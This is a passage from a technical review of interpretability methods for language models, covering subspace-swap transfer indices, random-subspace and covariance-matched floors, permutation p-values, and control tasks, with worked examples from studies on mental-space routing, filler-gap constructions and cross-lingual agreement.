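All three averages are above the 0.7 threshold, but the seed ranges for Qwen and Falcon3 extend below it, so a different seed could have made either model "partial". Falcon3 is above the threshold by 0.011, about 0.7 percentage points of flip rate, or roughly one item in each test set of 160. Steele and colleagues describe transfer as reaching the ceiling in Qwen and as partial in Falcon3, but the two models' flip rates are nearly the same. I would put little weight on which side of 0.7 a model falls and more on the finding that all three are far above the floor.

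A smaller subspace, of rank four, did about as well, with indices of 0.79 in Qwen, 0.82 in Pythia and 0.71 in Falcon3. At rank two, transfer fell by 0.14 in Qwen and 0.22 in Pythia, but was 0.75 in Falcon3. Transfer therefore seems to need only about four directions, and fewer in Falcon3.

The effect also extends to a builder outside the original nine. Subspaces trained on past-tense items changed the answer on future-tense items 81% of the time in Qwen, 90% in Pythia and 83% in Falcon3. The floor was 27% to 33%. If the ceiling is again 1.00, the indices fall between about 0.72 and 0.86. Each result comes from a single seed.

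### How much the floor matters

In the transfer test, random rank-eight subspaces changed the answer 28% to 38% of the time. For Qwen, a cross-task score of 0.83 and a floor of 0.37 give

(0.83 − 0.37) / (1 − 0.37) = 0.46 / 0.63 = 0.73

Now suppose, hypothetically, that the floor had been 0.58. The same cross-task score would give

(0.83 − 0.58) / (1 − 0.58) = 0.25 / 0.42 = 0.60

The trained subspace would have changed just as many answers, but the verdict would drop from unified to partial. For a score of 0.83, this happens once the floor passes about 0.43. A floor of 0.58 is plausible because the researchers measured a similar one for rank-one subspaces in a different experiment, but that measurement doesn't apply to their rank-eight transfer test.

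Every index should also be reported with its floor. Qwen's lowest index for any seed was 0.67, and the cross-task flip rate for that seed was at least 0.81. Together these imply a floor of at least 0.40, slightly above the reported range of 0.28 to 0.38. The floor may vary more between seeds or target tasks than that range suggests, or the averaging may have been done in a different order. The index is close enough to the bar that a difference of this size in the floor can change whether the index passes.

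### Which ceiling to use

Steele and colleagues take the ceiling from the source task. Juan and colleagues use the same formula but take the ceiling from the target task, so their index measures how much of the effect of the target's own subspace the source's subspace can reproduce. The two versions agree when every within-task score is 1.00. In their own experiment the within-task scores run from 69% to 86%, so the choice matters. For example, if a hypothetical cross-task score is 0.60, the floor is 0.10, the source's ceiling is 0.86 and the target's is 0.69, the index is 0.66 with the source's ceiling and 0.85 with the target's.

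The target's ceiling seems the better choice when tasks differ in difficulty, because a subspace trained on another task then doesn't score low merely for being tested on a target where no subspace works well. Scores can exceed 1 if that subspace works better on the target than the target's own subspace.

Juan and colleagues tested Gemma 4 12B, a Google model that accepts text and images, on addition and subtraction problems in both formats. Subspaces transferred fairly well between addition and subtraction, with an average index of 0.77. Between text and images the average was 0.46, but the index was 0.58 from images to text and 0.33 from text to images, a difference that a single average for each pair of tasks would have hidden.

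Text and images had something in common despite the low scores. When the researchers fitted a rotation and one scaling factor to convert changes in one subspace into changes in the other, transfer between formats for the same operation rose from 0.53 to 0.91 on held-out problems. A random rotation did not produce this improvement. The two formats seem to arrange numbers in the same pattern but along different directions, which is evidence against a shared subspace but is compatible with a shared operation.

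### What an average over the matrix hides

In all three models, a subspace trained on paintings controls the other tasks less well than subspaces trained on the other builders do. The weakness appears only when paintings are the training task, so it runs along a row of the matrix of mental spaces, not down a column.

An average can easily hide a weak row. Paintings supply four of the twenty transfer cells. If, hypothetically, those averaged 0.53 and the other sixteen averaged 0.78, the overall index would still be 0.73. A claim that one mechanism serves all five builders requires transfer in every row, so the lowest cell is more informative than the mean.

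A painting subspace trained on "in the painting" also worked on items that used "shows", "depicts" or "according to". On those items, the swap produced the painting's colour at least 98% of the time in Qwen. Differences in wording therefore don't explain why the subspace transfers less well to other kinds of space.

Transfer between belief and the possibility and hypothetical builders was slightly above the usual level for builders of different kinds, by 0.03 to 0.09. Beliefs therefore do not stand out in the same way, although formal semantics sets them apart most sharply. This supports Fauconnier's grouping, but semanticists set belief apart because swapping two names for the same thing can make a belief report false, and the items don't test this property.

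The direction of transfer matters here too. In a related experiment on a larger model, Qwen2.5-14B, Steele and colleagues compared colours the text states with colours the model has to derive. For hypotheticals, a subspace trained on stated colours recovered 0.33 of its own effect on derived ones, while the reverse transfer recovered 0.86. The imbalance disappeared in Mistral-Small-24B, and they sensibly decline to interpret it.

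### The same four colours in every task

All the tasks in the matrix share their answer words, which can make a subspace look more general than it is. Thavarasa and Sukumar (2026) give an example in *Test, then Route*. Their models followed rules such as "if the number is greater than 5, output dog, otherwise output cat", and they looked for a subspace that routes the result of the test to the right word. In each of three models, they found one that swapped "dog" and "cat" on every held-out item, but it had almost no effect on a different pair of words.

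In Gemma-3-4B, where the prompt's language was also varied, the subspace still worked about 98% of the time in other languages as long as the answers were "dog" and "cat", so it had captured something about those two words. Training on two pairs of words together didn't help much, because the subspace then worked every time on both pairs but at most 1% of the time on a third, "fox" and "owl".

The transfer matrix for mental spaces is more like the test across languages than the test across words, because it changes the builder and keeps the colours the same. We would expect high transfer from a shared router, but also from a subspace that carries the colour itself.

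Steele and colleagues have a good test for whether the swapped subspace carries a colour or selects a space. They take the source from a painting context with a colour that differs from those in the base item. The model should answer with the source's colour if the subspace carries a colour, and with the base item's own painting colour if it selects a space. In Qwen models of three sizes, including the 3B model from the transfer test, the answer moved to the base item's painting colour, and the source's colour came up at most 13% of the time. This is strong evidence that a painting router exists. However, they did not score the five-builder matrix this way, so it remains unclear how much of the transfer between builders is routing.

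Another reason for doubt is that Pythia has the highest transfer index of the three models, but in a separate test with one to four spaces per object, it answered questions about them at chance level. Qwen was right at least 85% of the time. It is unclear what a router would do in a model that can't report the right space's colour when asked. Thavarasa and Sukumar avoid this problem by analysing a model only if it gets at least 85% of the task right.

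### Separate subspaces for reporting and reasoning

Steele and colleagues also tested whether a model reasons from the same colour that it reports. They added a sorting rule that sent blue and green objects to Anna and red and brown ones to Ben. They then trained one subspace to change the reported colour and another to change the recipient, and measured the effect of each on both answers.

| Model | Subspace trained to change | Reported colour changes | Recipient changes |
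|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | the colour | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | the recipient | 0.32 | 1.00 |
| Falcon3-3B | the colour | 1.00 | 0.49 |
| Falcon3-3B | the recipient | 0.29 | 1.00 |

In Qwen, the swap can change the reported colour every time without ever changing who gets the object. The effect in the other direction, 0.32, is no larger than the random floor in the transfer test, although the researchers give no separate floor for this effect. The result is less clear in Falcon3, where changing the colour also changed the recipient about half the time. Pythia can't apply the rule, so it provides no evidence either way.

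These items open only one space, so they don't show that different spaces have different routers. They do limit what we can conclude from the transfer matrix, because its scores measure the colour that the model reports. A subspace that controls this report in every kind of space might still not affect the model's inferences. The result also comes from only one rule and one seed per model.

### Present beliefs, past beliefs and reality

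The results hardest to reconcile with a single router come from comparing closely related spaces. In a companion paper, *Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot*, Steele, Wen and Han (2026) used items in which Anna believes that a cup is blue when it is really red. They swapped subspaces at the colour word, where they locate the value slot, and at the end of the question, where they locate the router. For the router, they used sources with a different object and colour, as in the painting test.

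A subspace trained on beliefs at the colour word worked almost as well for reality, and vice versa. At the question, a subspace trained on beliefs switched the answer from the real colour to the believed one every time, and one trained on reality did the opposite, with no sign of the source's colour. But on the other task, each recovered at most 0.28 of the effect of the subspace trained on it, below the researchers' preset limit of 0.30 for calling two routers separate.

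Steele and colleagues applied the same method to present beliefs and past ones, such as "Alice used to believe the cup was blue". The subspaces at the colour word again transferred almost fully. At the question, the present-belief router worked on every present-belief item and no past-belief item, and the past-belief router did the reverse. This held in two sizes of Qwen and in OLMo-2-7B-Instruct. Items that placed a painting inside a belief gave the same pattern.

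| Spaces compared | Position of the swap | Transfer (0 = random floor, 1 = full effect) |
|---|---|---|
| Belief and reality | Colour word | 0.87–0.95 |
| Belief and reality | End of the question | At most 0.28 |
| Present and past belief | Colour word | At least 0.90 |
| Present and past belief | End of the question | 0.00 |
| Belief and a painting inside a belief | Colour word | 0.97 |
| Belief and a painting inside a belief | End of the question | At most 0.02 |
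| Five single builders | Final mention of the object | 0.71–0.89 (averages for three models) |

The comparisons of past with present belief also use larger models than the five-builder matrix, because small models often misread phrases like "Alice used to believe". Most of these larger models are instruction-tuned, while the matrix comes from base models of about 3 billion parameters.

### How the authors reconcile these results

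Steele and colleagues argue that the findings are compatible. The high transfer is between "marked" spaces, which a sentence has to introduce with a special phrase, while belief and reality dissociate because reality is the default. On this view, one router could serve all the marked spaces and another could return the model to reality.

That explains the result for belief and reality, but not the one for past and present beliefs, since both of those are marked. The paper's second explanation is that when a sentence combines two builders, the model creates a new router for the combination and keeps using the same value slot. Together the two explanations cover all the data, but they give "one mechanism" a quite limited meaning, namely one router for spaces with a single builder, a separate one for reality, and a new one for each combination.

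Differences between the tests may explain part of the conflict. The transfer matrix may overstate sharing, since a subspace that only carries a colour would also score well. The router comparisons may understate it. Training a router to tell a past belief from a present one selects whatever separates them, as the paper acknowledges for combined spaces, so it could leave out any machinery they share.

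The paper leaves open whether the routers for two marked spaces, such as a painting and a belief, would also prove separate when tested as a pair. Running the five-builder matrix with mismatched colours on the original three models would test this directly. Suppose that a cup is blue in reality and green in a painting, and that the source says Anna believes a hat is brown. After the belief subspace is swapped, the model should answer "green" if the router is shared, "brown" if the subspace carries a colour, and still "blue" if paintings and beliefs have separate routers.

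## Setting the floor with random subspaces

The floor in a transfer test shows whether a random subspace of the same size would have done as well as the learned one. To set it, a researcher draws directions at random, swaps them in the same way as the learned ones, and scores the result. Because the random subspace isn't trained, the floor doesn't show whether training could have found a successful subspace in a model that lacks the mechanism. Ruling that out requires a trained null baseline.

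### How much a random subspace carries

The difference between a source state and a base state is a vector in d dimensions. Its squared length equals the sum of its squared components along any d orthonormal directions. If the directions are random, each accounts for the same share of that sum on average, 1/d, so k of them account for k/d.

Each state in Qwen2.5-3B has 2,048 numbers, so a random rank-eight subspace contains on average 8/2,048, or 0.4%, of the squared length of the difference between two states. The swap therefore changes the state by about 6% of the full difference, since 0.06² is roughly 0.004. The share of squared length varies between draws, but it exceeds 1% in fewer than one draw in a hundred.

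The effect on the output should be just as small. Tanyel and Ayvaz prove that, to first order, a swap along P changes the log odds by tr(PᵀMP) on average, and whole-state patching changes them by tr M. The matrix M combines the state differences with the output's sensitivity to each direction, and tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal. Averaged over uniformly random subspaces, PPᵀ is k/d times the identity matrix, so a random swap has, on average, k/d of the whole-state effect. If whole-state patching moves the log odds by 7, a random rank-eight swap should move them by about 0.03, enough to change only answers that were already almost evenly balanced.

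Some published floors are close to zero. In their companion paper on belief, Steele and colleagues swapped subspaces at the colour word, and random ones changed the answer at most 3% of the time. *A Low-Rank Subspace Analysis of LLM Interventions* (2026) removed rank-two subspaces instead of swapping them, and found that learned ones had 24 to 319 times the effect of random ones. These ratios are less impressive than they sound, because two random directions in a model with 4,096 dimensions carry only 0.05% of a vector's squared length. Removing them does almost nothing, so even a small effect from a learned subspace would produce a large ratio.

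The floor can be substantial in small models. *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers* (2026) used a model with 64 dimensions, where eight random directions carry an eighth of the squared length. Removing random subspaces of rank two, four or eight lowered accuracy considerably, but removing a subspace from which a classifier could decode distance had almost no effect. The random control makes this negative result convincing because it shows that removing so few directions can do damage in this model.

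### Which random directions to draw

The k/d average holds for any difference vector if the subspace is uniformly random, meaning that all orientations are equally likely. But a model's states vary far more along some directions than others. A trained subspace tends to use the directions with large differences, which a uniformly random subspace mostly misses.

Suppose 90% of the squared difference between states is spread evenly over 20 of 2,048 directions. Eight directions drawn uniformly from the whole space carry 0.4% of the squared difference, while eight drawn from within those 20 carry 36%, about ninety times as much, without any training. A learned subspace could easily beat a control drawn from the whole space just by lying where states vary.

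Covariance-matched draws address this by generating random vectors that vary in the same way as real states (with the same covariance), then making them orthonormal. In *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2*, Lee and Heimersheim (2024) show that the choice of distribution can matter, although they added vectors to states instead of swapping subspaces. In GPT2-small, on about two million tokens of text, directions drawn to match the covariance changed the model's predictions more than uniform ones of the same length.

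Wes Gurnee had found that sparse autoencoders, which approximate a state as a sum of a few learned features, make errors that disrupt the output much more than random changes of equal size. Compared with covariance-matched changes, the errors were no longer unusually disruptive at the layer Lee and Heimersheim studied most closely, though the result varied between layers.

They also corrected an earlier baseline of Heimersheim's own, which moved each state towards a randomly generated one. This subtracted part of the original state as well as adding something new, and the subtraction alone made the change more disruptive. A random control needs to go through the same operations as whatever it is compared with.

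It is less clear whether matching the covariance is enough. Lee and Heimersheim found that covariance-matched random directions and differences between pairs of real states had similar effects on the output. *Features that Make a Difference* (2024), also studying GPT-2, found that from layer 3 onwards the output was more sensitive to real differences than to either kind of random direction. The first study measured the effects of changes of various sizes, while the second used the gradient, which describes the effects of very small ones. Differences between real states from unrelated inputs are probably the safer control.

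A matched control can also be too strict. In the key/keys pairs, the noun's number is almost the only thing that differs between source and base. Directions drawn to match those differences would often include the number direction itself, so a real mechanism would barely beat them. Estimating the covariance from ordinary text reduces this problem.

The third option is to match the size of the change. *LLMs are Bayesian, In Expectation, Not in Realization* (2025) drew a random subspace at right angles to the learned one, then rescaled its component to the same length as the learned component. Enforcing the right angle makes little difference for uniform draws at low rank, because two random subspaces are already nearly perpendicular. *Bridging the Knowledge-Prediction Gap in LLMs on Multiple-Choice Questions* (2025) puts their average angle at 88.7° in about 4,000 dimensions. The rescaling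 matters much more, because it can enlarge a tiny random change many times.

| Random control | Question it answers | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform subspace | Would any k directions do? | Very easy to beat at low rank in a large model |
| Covariance-matched subspace | Would any k directions along which states vary do? | May contain part of the mechanism |
| Norm-matched vector | Would any change of this size do? | May push the state somewhere it never normally goes |

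For a transfer claim, the covariance-matched floor is the most useful of the three, and uniform draws are cheap enough to report alongside it.

### Steering with random vectors

Steering adds a vector to the state at a strength the researcher chooses, and it needs no source run during the intervention. The usual control is a random vector of the same length, so the k/d calculation doesn't apply and the floor can be high.

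Steele and colleagues built a steering vector by subtracting the average state for the real colour from the average state for the alternative colour. It produced the alternative colour 48% of the time. Twenty random vectors of the same length did so between 16% and 58% of the time, averaging 40%, so the hand-built vector was not clearly better than a random one.

A single random draw could easily have led to a different conclusion. Three random vectors, tested at one layer with the same procedure, gave rates ranging from 2% to 57%. A score of 48% looks like a gain of 46 points against the lowest rate and a loss of 9 points against the highest.

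Each of the twenty random vectors also had its strength tuned in the same way as the steering vector, by trying several strengths and keeping the best result. A fair comparison requires this. If a useless vector's score at each of five strengths were drawn independently and uniformly between 0 and 0.6, its average score would be 0.3, but its best would average 0.5. Real scores at neighbouring strengths are not independent, so tuning raises the score by less, but comparing a tuned vector with an untuned control never favours the control.

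### Why one random direction should score 0.58

The rank-one swaps in the same paper have an even higher floor. The aim was to make Qwen2.5-3B give the painting's colour at a neutral mention of the object:

| Directions swapped | Score in one run | Mean over three seeds (range) |
|---|---|---|
| One random | 0.583 | 0.56 (0.53–0.58) |
| One hand-built (difference of averages) | 0.583 | 0.59 (0.58–0.62) |
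| One learned | 0.883 | 0.96 (0.88–1.00) |
| Two learned | 0.967 | not given |
| Four or more learned | 1.000 | not given |

The corresponding rank-one baselines were 0.58 in Pythia and 0.70 in Falcon3. Steele and colleagues call this floor leakage. In their account, a "full-magnitude" swap transfers the painting's colour along any direction.

That is hard to reconcile with the arithmetic. One random direction out of 2,048 accounts for about 0.05% of the squared difference, so swapping it moves the state by roughly 2% of the distance to the source. A change that small should hardly affect the output unless the researchers also rescaled it, which they don't mention when describing the swap. Leakage should also increase with rank, but the random rank-eight subspaces in the transfer test scored only 0.28 to 0.38. Those tests covered several kinds of space, so the comparison isn't exact.

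A simpler explanation is that the model often gives the painting's colour without any swap. The base item mentions both that colour and the real one, so a model picking between them at random would give the painting's colour half the time. Steele and colleagues also report that the late attention heads write the alternative colour into the output more strongly than the real one. This would explain why a random direction and a hand-built one have identical scores, since neither would be changing many answers. The near-zero floors at the colour word also fit this explanation. In the simplest of those tests, the target colour appears only in the source, so the model has little reason to give it without a swap.

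The swap experiment assumes a low no-intervention rate, which is the share of items on which the unmodified model already gives the target answer. There is some evidence against this assumption. In the companion paper's larger models, a neutral question about the object produced the real colour 75% to 100% of the time. The 3B model may behave differently, but the paper doesn't give its no-intervention rate.

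The meaning of the floor depends on the missing no-intervention rate. If that rate were 0.56, the random swap would have had no net effect, and the floor would only describe the items. If it were 0.10, the random swap would have converted about half of the remaining answers, which would suggest that something is wrong with the intervention itself. Both rates are necessary because the gap between them is the effect of an arbitrary swap.

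The learned direction scores above the floor under either explanation. But the researchers could avoid much of the uncertainty by scoring only items on which the unmodified model gives the real colour.

### Correcting for the no-intervention rate

Mittal, Elmoznino and colleagues build the no-intervention rate into their score in *Does learning the right latent variables necessarily improve in-context learning?* (2024). They trained small transformers on tasks such as Alchemy, in which potions change stones according to hidden rules that the model must infer from examples. They then used DAS to find a rank-ten subspace for one hidden rule, and swapped the activations in that subspace between two sets of examples that differed only in that rule.

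Changing a rule sometimes leaves the correct answer as it was, so a swap that does nothing still earns some credit. Mittal and colleagues therefore report

corrected score = (IIA − no-intervention rate) / (1 − no-intervention rate)

A corrected score of 0 means the swap did no better than making no swap, and 1 means it always produced the predicted answer. In the two-neuron network that computes "and", making no swap scores 75% before correction, and swapping the wrong neuron scores 94%. The correction lowers the 94% to 75%, which is also the neuron's flip rate.

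By this measure, they could control the hidden rules in a transformer that had to compress its examples into a single vector, but not in a standard transformer. A random floor is still needed. The correction removes the score that making no swap would earn, but a swap could still score well because any ten directions would have worked.

### Random bases and a same-context reference

*Emergent Structured Representations Support Flexible In-Context Inference in Large Language Models* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compares its scores with a random floor and an upper reference. The models read descriptions paired with words, then had to name the object in a new description, such as "dried grape". The researchers looked for a subspace whose structure stayed the same across the middle and late layers, and did not train it to change the output.

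The researchers scored each swap by the change in log probabilities, so an intervention that does nothing scores zero. Random orthonormal bases of the same rank set the floor. To test transfer, they took a subspace found with one set of examples, converted a change in it to fit a second set, and applied it there. The upper reference was the same change made with the second set's own subspace. In Llama-3.1 70B, transfer came close to this reference and was far above the random floor.

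The results were weaker in smaller models, and in Qwen2.5-3B random subspaces often did as well as the derived one or better. Xu and colleagues suggest that small models rely on more diffuse representations. But the subspaces also take up very different shares of the state:

| Model | Rank of the subspace | Dimensions of the state | Share a random subspace carries (k/d) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1 70B | 1,180 | 8,192 | 14% |
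| Qwen2.5-32B | 1,221 | 5,120 | 24% |
| Llama-3.1 8B | 1,250 | 4,096 | 31% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1,292 | 3,584 | 36% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 1,537 | 2,048 | 75% |

A random subspace in Qwen2.5-3B already transfers three quarters of the squared difference, which leaves little room for a better subspace to improve on it. Model size and k/d change together in this comparison, so it can't separate their effects.

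The share of dimensions removed is unlikely to explain everything. When Xu and colleagues raised the rank to 2,048 in Llama-3.1 70B, a quarter of the dimensions, removing a random subspace still had little effect and the derived one did much better. A high floor also doesn't explain why random subspaces sometimes did better than the derived one in Qwen2.5-3B. The derived subspace may leave out directions that the model needs. Repeating the Qwen2.5-3B test at a rank of about 295, to match the 14% share in the largest model, would show how much of the difference comes from the subspace's size.

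### How many draws, and what they can prove

Random subspaces need no training, so a large number of draws costs little. A reasonable procedure is:

1. Run the test items without a swap and record how often the model already gives the target answer.
2. Draw m random subspaces of the same rank as the learned one. For uniform draws, fill a d-by-k matrix with independent normal random numbers and make its columns orthonormal.
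3. Swap each one at the same layer and position, with the same pairs of inputs and the same scoring rule.
4. Give every draw the same tuning as the learned subspace. If the learned one gets its best layer or strength, so does each random one.
5. Count the number b of random subspaces that match or beat the learned score, and calculate p = (1 + b)/(m + 1).

The added ones in (b + 1)/(m + 1) count the learned subspace as one of the draws it is compared with. If it were another random draw, it would be equally likely to take any of the m + 1 places in the ranking, so it would come first with probability 1/(m + 1). Using b/m instead would give a p-value of zero whenever no random draw did as well. Phipson and Smyth (2016), in *Permutation P-values Should Never Be Zero*, found this mistake in much of the genomics literature, where it understates p-values by about 1/m. *Exact testing with random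 permutations* (2014) gives the conditions under which the formula is exact for permutation tests.

The number of draws limits how small p can be:

| Random draws | Smallest possible p-value |
|---|---|
| 3 | 0.25 |
| 15 | 0.063 |
| 20 | 0.048 |
| 99 | 0.01 |
| 999 | 0.001 |

*A Low-Rank Subspace Analysis of LLM Interventions* uses 15 random draws per layer. The smallest p-value this method can give with 15 draws is 1/16, or about 0.063, so no single layer could reach 0.05, however large the learned effect. In the steering experiment, at least one of the 20 random vectors beat the hand-built one, so p is at least 2/21, or about 0.095.

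Testing many layers or pairs of tasks creates more chances for a false positive. Xu and colleagues handled a similar problem with thousands of attention heads by randomly flipping the signs of the measured effects 5,000 times, keeping only the largest effect for any head each time, and using those maxima to set the threshold. The same approach works for subspaces if the learned subspace's best score across all the layers is compared with each random subspace's best score. For a claim about a whole transfer matrix, each random subspace's scores can instead be averaged over all the cells, so that only one ranking is needed.

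A low p-value means only that the learned subspace does better than typical random ones. Training selected the subspace for its score on the training task, so a low p-value on that task is almost guaranteed. The comparison is more informative on a task not used in training.

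## Adding control tasks where transfer should fail

A subspace can beat every random subspace on a new task and still have little to do with the claimed mechanism. For example, training may find a direction to which the model's output is unusually sensitive. Swapping it may change answers about grammar, arithmetic and geography alike, while swapping random directions changes hardly any.

In *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?* (2026), ablating five attention heads selected on a copying task had an average effect of 0.412 nats (units of natural-log probability) on new copying examples. Random heads averaged 0.029, and none of 1,000 random draws matched the selected five. But ablating the five also had an effect of 0.273 on arithmetic. The difference between the two effects, 0.139, is within the range for random heads, whose differences mostly fell between −0.130 and 0.163.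 The selected heads clearly matter for copying, but they may matter about as much for other tasks.

### Four kinds of control

A control task is one on which a genuine mechanism should have no effect. Three of the controls below fit this definition. The exception is the new-words control, where a genuine mechanism should still work.

| Control | Example | Expected result | Explanation it tests |
|---|---|---|---|
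| Unrelated task | Swap a number subspace between "James lied because" and "Mary lied because" | "He" does not become "she" | The subspace moves any output |
| Same context, arbitrary labels | After "The man near the cabinet", score "dog" and "give" instead of "is" and "are" | Little or no shift | The method can produce any answer it is trained to produce |
| Same labels, unrelated context | Swap a subspace trained on questions between "that boy ran" (full stop next) and "that boy liked" ("him" next) | Little or no shift | The subspace pushes towards particular words |
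| New words, same structure | Score "has" and "have" instead of "is" and "are", or use new nouns | The verb still switches | The subspace is tied to the training words |

A control task is informative only if intervening on some subspace could change the answer. If the model can't do the task, or the source and base inputs don't differ in anything relevant to it, no intervention will change the answer and every subspace will appear specific. Training a subspace on the control task itself is a good check, because intervening on that subspace should change the answer.

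*Logical subspace in LLMs* (2026) combines several of these controls. It tests its interventions on logical reasoning on other tasks too, such as word recall, exam questions and multiplication. Most of the multiple-choice tasks use the same labels as the logic task, 1 and 2, so a general push towards "1" would show up in them. The study also repeats the same exam questions with the labels A and B, which should change any effect that depends on the labels.

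### Arbitrary labels in CausalGym

CausalGym includes an arbitrary-label version of each of its 29 grammatical tasks. In the gender task, for example, "dog" replaces "he" and "give" replaces "she". The model has no rule connecting these words to gender, so if DAS can learn to produce them, its success reflects the power of the search.

They define selectivity as the log-odds effect on the real labels minus the effect on the arbitrary ones. For Pythia-1.4B, the averages over all tasks are:

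| Source of the direction | Effect on real labels | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|
| DAS | 9.58 | 2.99 |
| Linear probe (a classifier trained to read the property) | 3.48 | 4.08 |
| Difference of averages | 3.06 | 3.21 |
| Random | 0.02 | 0.03 |

DAS has nearly 500 times the effect of a random direction. But at the positions where it did best with the real labels, it also shifted the odds between "dog" and "give" by at least 6.6 on average, or 69% of its effect on the real labels. The probe has a much smaller effect but is more selective. Its selectivity can exceed its effect on the real labels because its swaps sometimes move the arbitrary words in the wrong direction.

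This control is much easier to pass if the researcher keeps the original subspace and only changes which words to score. Usually, neither context will strongly favor "dog" over "give". Even whole-state patching would then barely change the odds between them, since it can only reproduce the source's odds. This version can detect a subspace that disturbs the output indiscriminately, but it doesn't show what DAS could have achieved by training on the arbitrary labels.

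### Leaving other attributes alone

*RAVEL* (Huang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) adds the requirement that a swap change one attribute and leave the others alone. If a researcher swaps the continent subspace from Tokyo into a prompt about Paris, the model should place Paris in Asia but still answer that people there speak French. The Cause score is the share of swaps that change the intended attribute to the source's value. The Iso score is the share that leave another attribute unchanged. The overall score, Disentangle, is the average of the two.

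| Swap in Llama2-7B | Score on new entities | Score on new prompt wordings |
|---|---|---|
| Whole state | 40.5% | 39.5% |
| DAS | 56.5% | 57.3% |
| Multi-task DAS | 60.1% | 65.6% |

A swap that did nothing would score near 0% on Cause and near 100% on Iso, averaging about 50%. Ordinary DAS averages only about 7 points more. Reporting Cause and Iso separately is better because a subspace that changes everything can have the same average as one that changes almost nothing.

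Ordinary DAS is not trained to isolate an attribute. In one case, swapping a city's continent changed its time zone 62% of the time. Multi-task DAS adds a penalty for changing other attributes, which separated most pairs. It could not separate country from language or latitude from longitude, and neither could the other supervised methods. Country and language are closely related in the world, so the model may well store them together. Latitude and longitude are much less correlated, but both have numbers as answers, which may be part of the problem.

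A transfer test can include the same check. If a subspace trained on paintings changes what colour Alice believes a cup is, the researcher can also ask who holds the belief, and the answer should still be Alice.

### Seven English constructions

In "I know who the man liked", "who" is the object of "liked", and the usual place for an object, after the verb, is empty. Linguists call "who" the filler and the empty place the gap. The sentence can end after "liked", whereas "I know that the man liked" needs an object, such as "him". Many constructions have this filler-gap dependency, including relative clauses and clefts such as "It was the boy that the man liked".

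Boguraev, Potts and Mahowald (2025), in *Causal Interventions Reveal Shared Structure Across English Filler-Gap Constructions*, tested whether seven filler-gap constructions share a mechanism in Pythia models with 1.4, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters. They used DAS to learn one direction at each layer and position. In the main test, they trained on six constructions and tested on the seventh, holding out each in turn. They kept the best layer's score at each position, which favours high scores.

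One control was an unrelated task, subject-verb agreement, which also links distant words but involves no gap. The other had the same output words but no filler, with a full stop following "ran" and "him" following "liked". In single-clause sentences, transfer between filler-gap constructions was significantly higher than transfer to either control at every position. This held after a Holm-Bonferroni correction, which makes the significance threshold stricter when there are many comparisons.

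The same-label control is a fair test only at the verb. At earlier positions, the source and base differ in words such as "some" and "that", which don't affect whether a full stop comes next. Even a subspace that only pushed towards a full stop would have little to transfer there. The significant result at the verb is therefore the best evidence that the subspace does more than push towards a full stop.

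Boguraev and colleagues also varied whether the missing object was a person ("who") or a thing ("what"), a distinction called animacy. The coefficients of their regression for the 1.4B model imply the following average log-odds effects:

| Position of the swap | Trained constructions, same animacy | New construction, same animacy | Trained constructions, different animacy | New construction, different animacy |
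|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filler | 4.04 | 1.98 | 1.16 | 0.54 |
| "The" | 3.97 | 2.45 | 2.55 | 1.83 |
| Noun | 2.99 | 1.95 | 1.59 | 0.95 |
| Verb | 11.55 | 10.83 | 7.09 | 6.77 |

At the verb, the effect falls by 6% when the construction is new, and by 39% when the animacy changes within the trained constructions. The larger drop is surprising for a mechanism that tracks gaps, which should work the same way whether a person or a thing is missing. But changing the animacy usually also changes one of the output words from "him" to "it". The direction may be partly tied to those words, and some of the high transfer between constructions may come from their shared output words.

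Transfer was also weaker between sentences with different numbers of clauses. Directions trained on single-clause sentences worked up to the first noun in sentences like "I know who the nurse said that the man liked", as expected, because the two kinds of sentence are identical up to that point. The effect dropped at "said", stayed weak at the start of the second clause, and recovered by the final verb. The model may still use the same mechanism when it reaches the gap, but the single-clause directions don't explain how it carries the information there.

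### New words for the same structure

Kumon and Yanaka (2026) argue in *Fine-Grained Analysis of Shared Syntactic Mechanisms in Language Models* that earlier DAS studies, including the one on English constructions, did too little testing on new words. Kumon and Yanaka trained rank-one directions and tested them on two sets of sentences, one with the training vocabulary and one with entirely different words and a different template.

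In Pythia-1B, the DAS directions failed to generalise to the second set, while patching whole components gave similar results on both. This is a serious concern for the 2025 study because its test sentences came from the same templates as its training sentences. But the second set differed from the first in both words and template, so it is unclear which difference caused the failure. Patching whole components is also an easier test to pass because it has no trained directions to overfit.

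The patching results support a shared component-level mechanism for filler-gap dependencies. The same three attention heads were important across the seven constructions, while a control about capital cities gave a different pattern. Kumon and Yanaka found no such common pattern for negative polarity items, words like "any" and "ever" that need a context such as a negation or a question.

They then amplified the three heads and measured accuracy on BLiMP, a benchmark of grammatical and ungrammatical sentence pairs. Accuracy rose on most filler-gap sentences where there was room for improvement, but also on other kinds, including those with negative polarity items. The researchers suggest that these heads may track hierarchical sentence structure in general. An effect on a control task can therefore mean that the method is unselective or that the mechanism is broader than claimed.

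### Fifteen languages

Boguraev and colleagues (2026) tested transfer between languages for three constructions, using fifteen languages in total: number agreement in twelve, gender agreement of pronouns in thirteen, and filler-gap dependencies in seven. Two of the four models, mGPT and tiny-aya-base, are designed to be multilingual, and the others are Llama-3.2 models with about 1 and 3 billion parameters.

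The study has three controls:

- Other phenomena: a direction trained on one construction should not affect the other two.
- Random labels: a direction trained on the real answers should not affect "dog" and "give", or their equivalents in other languages.
- New grammatical labels: a direction trained on "is" and "are" should also work for "has" and "have".

Transfer between languages was significantly higher than transfer to the first two controls in every model, at every position and for every construction. The comparison with other phenomena is more convincing, because a direction that shifted outputs of every kind would fail it. The random-label control is the easier version and needs no retraining. But it may be slightly too strict in English, because "give" is grammatical after "The men near the cabinet", and a real number mechanism should make it somewhat more likely.

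For number agreement, the directions also worked on the new grammatical labels, with effects significantly above both controls in all four models. The evidence is weaker for filler-gap dependencies. Transfer to the new labels was above transfer to other phenomena in all twelve comparisons, but significantly above transfer to random labels in only four. In mGPT, the difference from random labels was not significant at any position. The researchers attribute the weaker results to the small number of languages and to their normalisation, which divides by an unusually high within-language effect. Both explanations are plausible, but there is still no good evidence that the filler-gap directions are independent of the output words.

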